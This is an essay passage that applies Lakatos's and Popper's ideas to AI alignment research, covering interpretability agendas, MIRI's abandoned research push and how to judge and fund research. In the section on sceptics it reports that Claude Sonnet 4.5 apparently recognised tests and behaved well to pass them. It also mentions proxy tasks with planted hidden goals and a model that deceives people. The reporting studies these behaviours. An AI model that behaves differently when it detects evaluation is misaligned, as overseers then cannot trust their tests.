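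The team, whose tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had gone badly earlier that year, openly acknowledged that it had spent much of 2024 designing SAEs that reconstructed a model's activations with less error. The error fell, but nobody could say how low it needed to be or what a slightly better SAE would make possible. Researchers who measure progress this way can report steady improvement without ever making a prediction that might fail.

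The team learned more from "proxy tasks", which it defines as objective tasks that track progress towards the real goal. Its prediction about SAE probes had failed on one such task, and SAEs had done poorly on others. But researchers had also used SAEs to find things they had not been looking for, such as signs that a model plans ahead, or internal features that track whether the model knows about a person or place.

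It is debatable how many of these discoveries count as progress for the ambitious agenda. Under Lakatos's test, they count only if the agenda's core idea predicted them. The idea that networks can be reverse-engineered completely does not imply that a model plans ahead, and finding no planning would not have counted against it. The discoveries show that the tools are useful, and the team attributes them to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". The ambitious agenda has done badly on the specific predictions the team describes. That is some evidence of degeneration, but a handful of tests over a few years is a short record compared with those of the programmes Lakatos had in mind.

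Google DeepMind "can't rule out" that the ambitious aim would succeed with time and investment, and calls it "one bet among several". It doesn't ask everyone to stop, but argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that the field was making progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations of how networks compute, and that a real understanding of mechanisms is more likely to carry over to future models. Gao cited as evidence OpenAI's work on small language models in which most of the weights are zero, which makes it much easier to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour. The DeepMind team had acknowledged some progress with models built to be interpretable, but saw no sign that the techniques would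 become efficient enough for the largest models.

The two sides also disagree about how to test ambitious work. DeepMind's team wants to judge it by its results on tasks, and a defender could object that this assumes the pragmatic aim. A steering vector that beats an SAE today does not show that complete understanding is impossible. But the team's proxy tasks need not be practical. In one, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to find it. In another, someone who claims to understand why a model deceives people has to name a small change to the prompt that will stop the deception. An ambitious agenda ought to do well at tasks like these if it is succeeding on its own terms.

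Gao's side could also commit to a prediction about scale, for example that explanations will stay just as simple as sparse models become ten times more capable. If that prediction failed, defenders of the approach would have to explain why, and would have less reason to expect the approach to work on the largest models.

To apply the team's criterion for a good proxy task, researchers ask whether success would convince them that they had made progress. They should also ask how much failure would discourage them.

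### A research push its leaders abandoned

Organisations rarely announce that their own agendas have failed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, began a new research push in 2017. In 2018 it explained that the push partly aimed to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than networks trained by gradient descent, and that MIRI would keep most of its results private. In its update for 2020, MIRI wrote that the push had "largely failed". Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its director at the time, Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in the push to make it the institute's main effort.

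This was admirable by Lakatos's standard of honesty, because MIRI did not claim that one more change of setup would rescue the work. But people can blame the failure on very different things. A pessimist might conclude that alignment is extremely hard, since a group that had thought about it for so long failed. A critic of MIRI might blame the method, and say that replacing gradient descent was a poor bet and that we can learn little from its failure about other approaches. Someone more sympathetic might blame the implementation, such as having too few researchers or too little time.

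MIRI has become more pessimistic about the whole field. In 2024 it said that technical research was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and it prioritized persuading governments and the public to stop the development of more powerful systems. Its reasons included the speed of AI progress as well as its own failure.

The failure alone is only weak evidence for pessimism, because such an ambitious project would probably have failed even if alignment were manageable. Suppose it had a 95% chance of failing if alignment is extremely hard and an 85% chance if it is not. The failure then raises the probability that alignment is extremely hard from 0.5 to only 0.53. To draw a stronger conclusion, the pessimist has to argue that the project would have had a good chance of success if alignment were manageable. Outsiders can't easily check that, because MIRI kept much of the work private and its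 public record shows that the push failed, but not how or where.

### Waiting for more capable models

When a method fails, some defenders say that it will work only on models more capable than any we have. Astronomy shows that such a postponement can be justified. If the Earth moves round the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, nearby stars should shift slightly against more distant ones over a year. Nobody saw the shift. Copernicus's supporters could say that the stars were too far away for existing instruments to detect it, and they were right, but astronomers did not measure the shift until 1838.

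The two encyclopedias describe this case differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory was "born 'refuted'", because astronomers failed to see what it predicted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as Popper's example of a theory that at first made no refutable predictions and became scientific once astronomers worked out how to test it. Both descriptions can be defended. The theory predicted a shift but didn't specify how far away the stars were, so the shift could be too small for any given instrument to detect. Astronomers could refute only a version that also specified the distance.

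Similar claims about AI have sometimes been correct. Moral self-correction emerged only at about 22 billion parameters, so someone who had predicted this after failures on smaller models would have been right. Researchers also could not study some problems on earlier models because those models did not yet show the behaviour. Google DeepMind recommends waiting for more capable models when the best available proxy tasks are very limited.

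Nobody can test such a claim today, but its defenders can say what would count against it later. They can replace the open-ended "It will work on more capable models" with "It will work on models that can finish a week's programming unaided," which will become testable when those models exist. AI has advanced quickly enough that some claims postponed in 2023 are probably testable already, and their defenders should check.

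Suppose a researcher gives a core idea a probability of 0.5. She also thinks that, if the idea is right, each new generation of models has an even chance of being capable enough for it to work, given that the earlier ones were not. Three generations of failure should then lower the probability to 0.11. If her confidence hasn't changed by then, she either never believed those odds or has moved the threshold each time.

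Defenders can also make some predictions about existing models. If the method fails because models aren't capable enough, it should usually work somewhat better on today's best models than on weaker ones. Some abilities appear suddenly, so the absence of a trend doesn't refute this defense, but the defender then needs an independent reason to expect a sudden change. Defenders also can't consistently dismiss failures on current models as irrelevant while presenting successes on the same models as evidence.

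### Sceptics who call every success contrived

Sceptics can protect their views in the same way. Suppose someone believes that interpretability will never help with safety. When researchers find a hidden goal in a model, the sceptic replies that the researchers planted it themselves. When a method works on a small model, the sceptic says that the model was too simple, and when it works on a large one, that the task was artificial. Each objection may be reasonable, but "every success is contrived" is as open-ended as "some setup will work". It fits any result, so it can't be used to predict the next one.

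Popper made a similar complaint about psychoanalysis. A psychoanalyst could say that a man who pushes a child into the water is acting on a repressed desire, and that a man who jumps in to save the child has successfully redirected the same desire. Because the theory could explain either action, neither was evidence for it. A sceptic who counts failures as confirmation and dismisses successes as contrived has the same problem.

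Specific objections can be tested, and several objections to these methods have been correct. Sceptics could point out that debate had beaten only a weak baseline, which predicted that its advantage would shrink in a fairer comparison. Researchers then ran one, and the result was largely as predicted, with debate losing some of its advantage. A sceptic can also commit to a standard beforehand, such as requiring a method to help solve a problem that arose in a commercial model without being planted there and that ordinary methods had failed to solve.

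One recent case comes close to that standard. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognizing tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with recognizing tests, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. Nobody had planted the problem, and it was hard to solve by improving the tests because a capable model can often tell that they are artificial.

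A sceptic can still object that subtracting the direction may have caused the bad behaviour by damaging the model. DeepMind's team acknowledges that such side effects are difficult to rule out. The objection is fair because researchers can test it, for example by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size. If those also produced misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time, the sceptic would be right about this case. Otherwise, the sceptic should give the method some credit.

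The most effective direction in this case came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them. So one result can support the broad claim that working with a model's internals is useful while counting against the narrower claim that SAEs are the best way to do it.

### Unfalsifiable, or not worth funding now?

An agenda can be testable and still be a bad use of money. By the time Einstein explained Mercury's orbit, astronomers knew how to look for Vulcan, but another search would have wasted telescope time. An agenda can also be worth funding when it can't yet be tested. Better telescopes were worth building in the centuries when nobody could detect the movement of the stars, partly because they had many other uses.

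Whether to fund an agenda depends on how likely it is to succeed, how valuable success would be, how long it would take, and what else the same people could do. Suppose one agenda has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 units and another has a 50% chance of producing something worth 8. Their expected values are 5 and 4, so a funder who cares only about the average result should choose the first. If the first would take fifteen years and its results would be needed in five, the funder should choose the second, even though the first agenda's core idea is just as probable as before.

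The Google DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values results that arrive in two to five, because it thinks very advanced AI might arrive that soon. It gave SAEs a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. Someone who expects advanced AI to take much longer could accept all of the team's experimental results and reasonably continue with the ambitious aim.

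A funder can turn down an agenda without refuting it. Defenders sometimes respond that nobody has refuted their idea, and they may be right, but that doesn't show the decision was wrong. Critics can fairly call an agenda unfalsifiable only if its defenders can't or won't say which results would lower their confidence, not because it is slow or expensive. An agenda whose defenders don't name such results is also harder to fund sensibly, because neither its supporters nor its funders will know when to stop.
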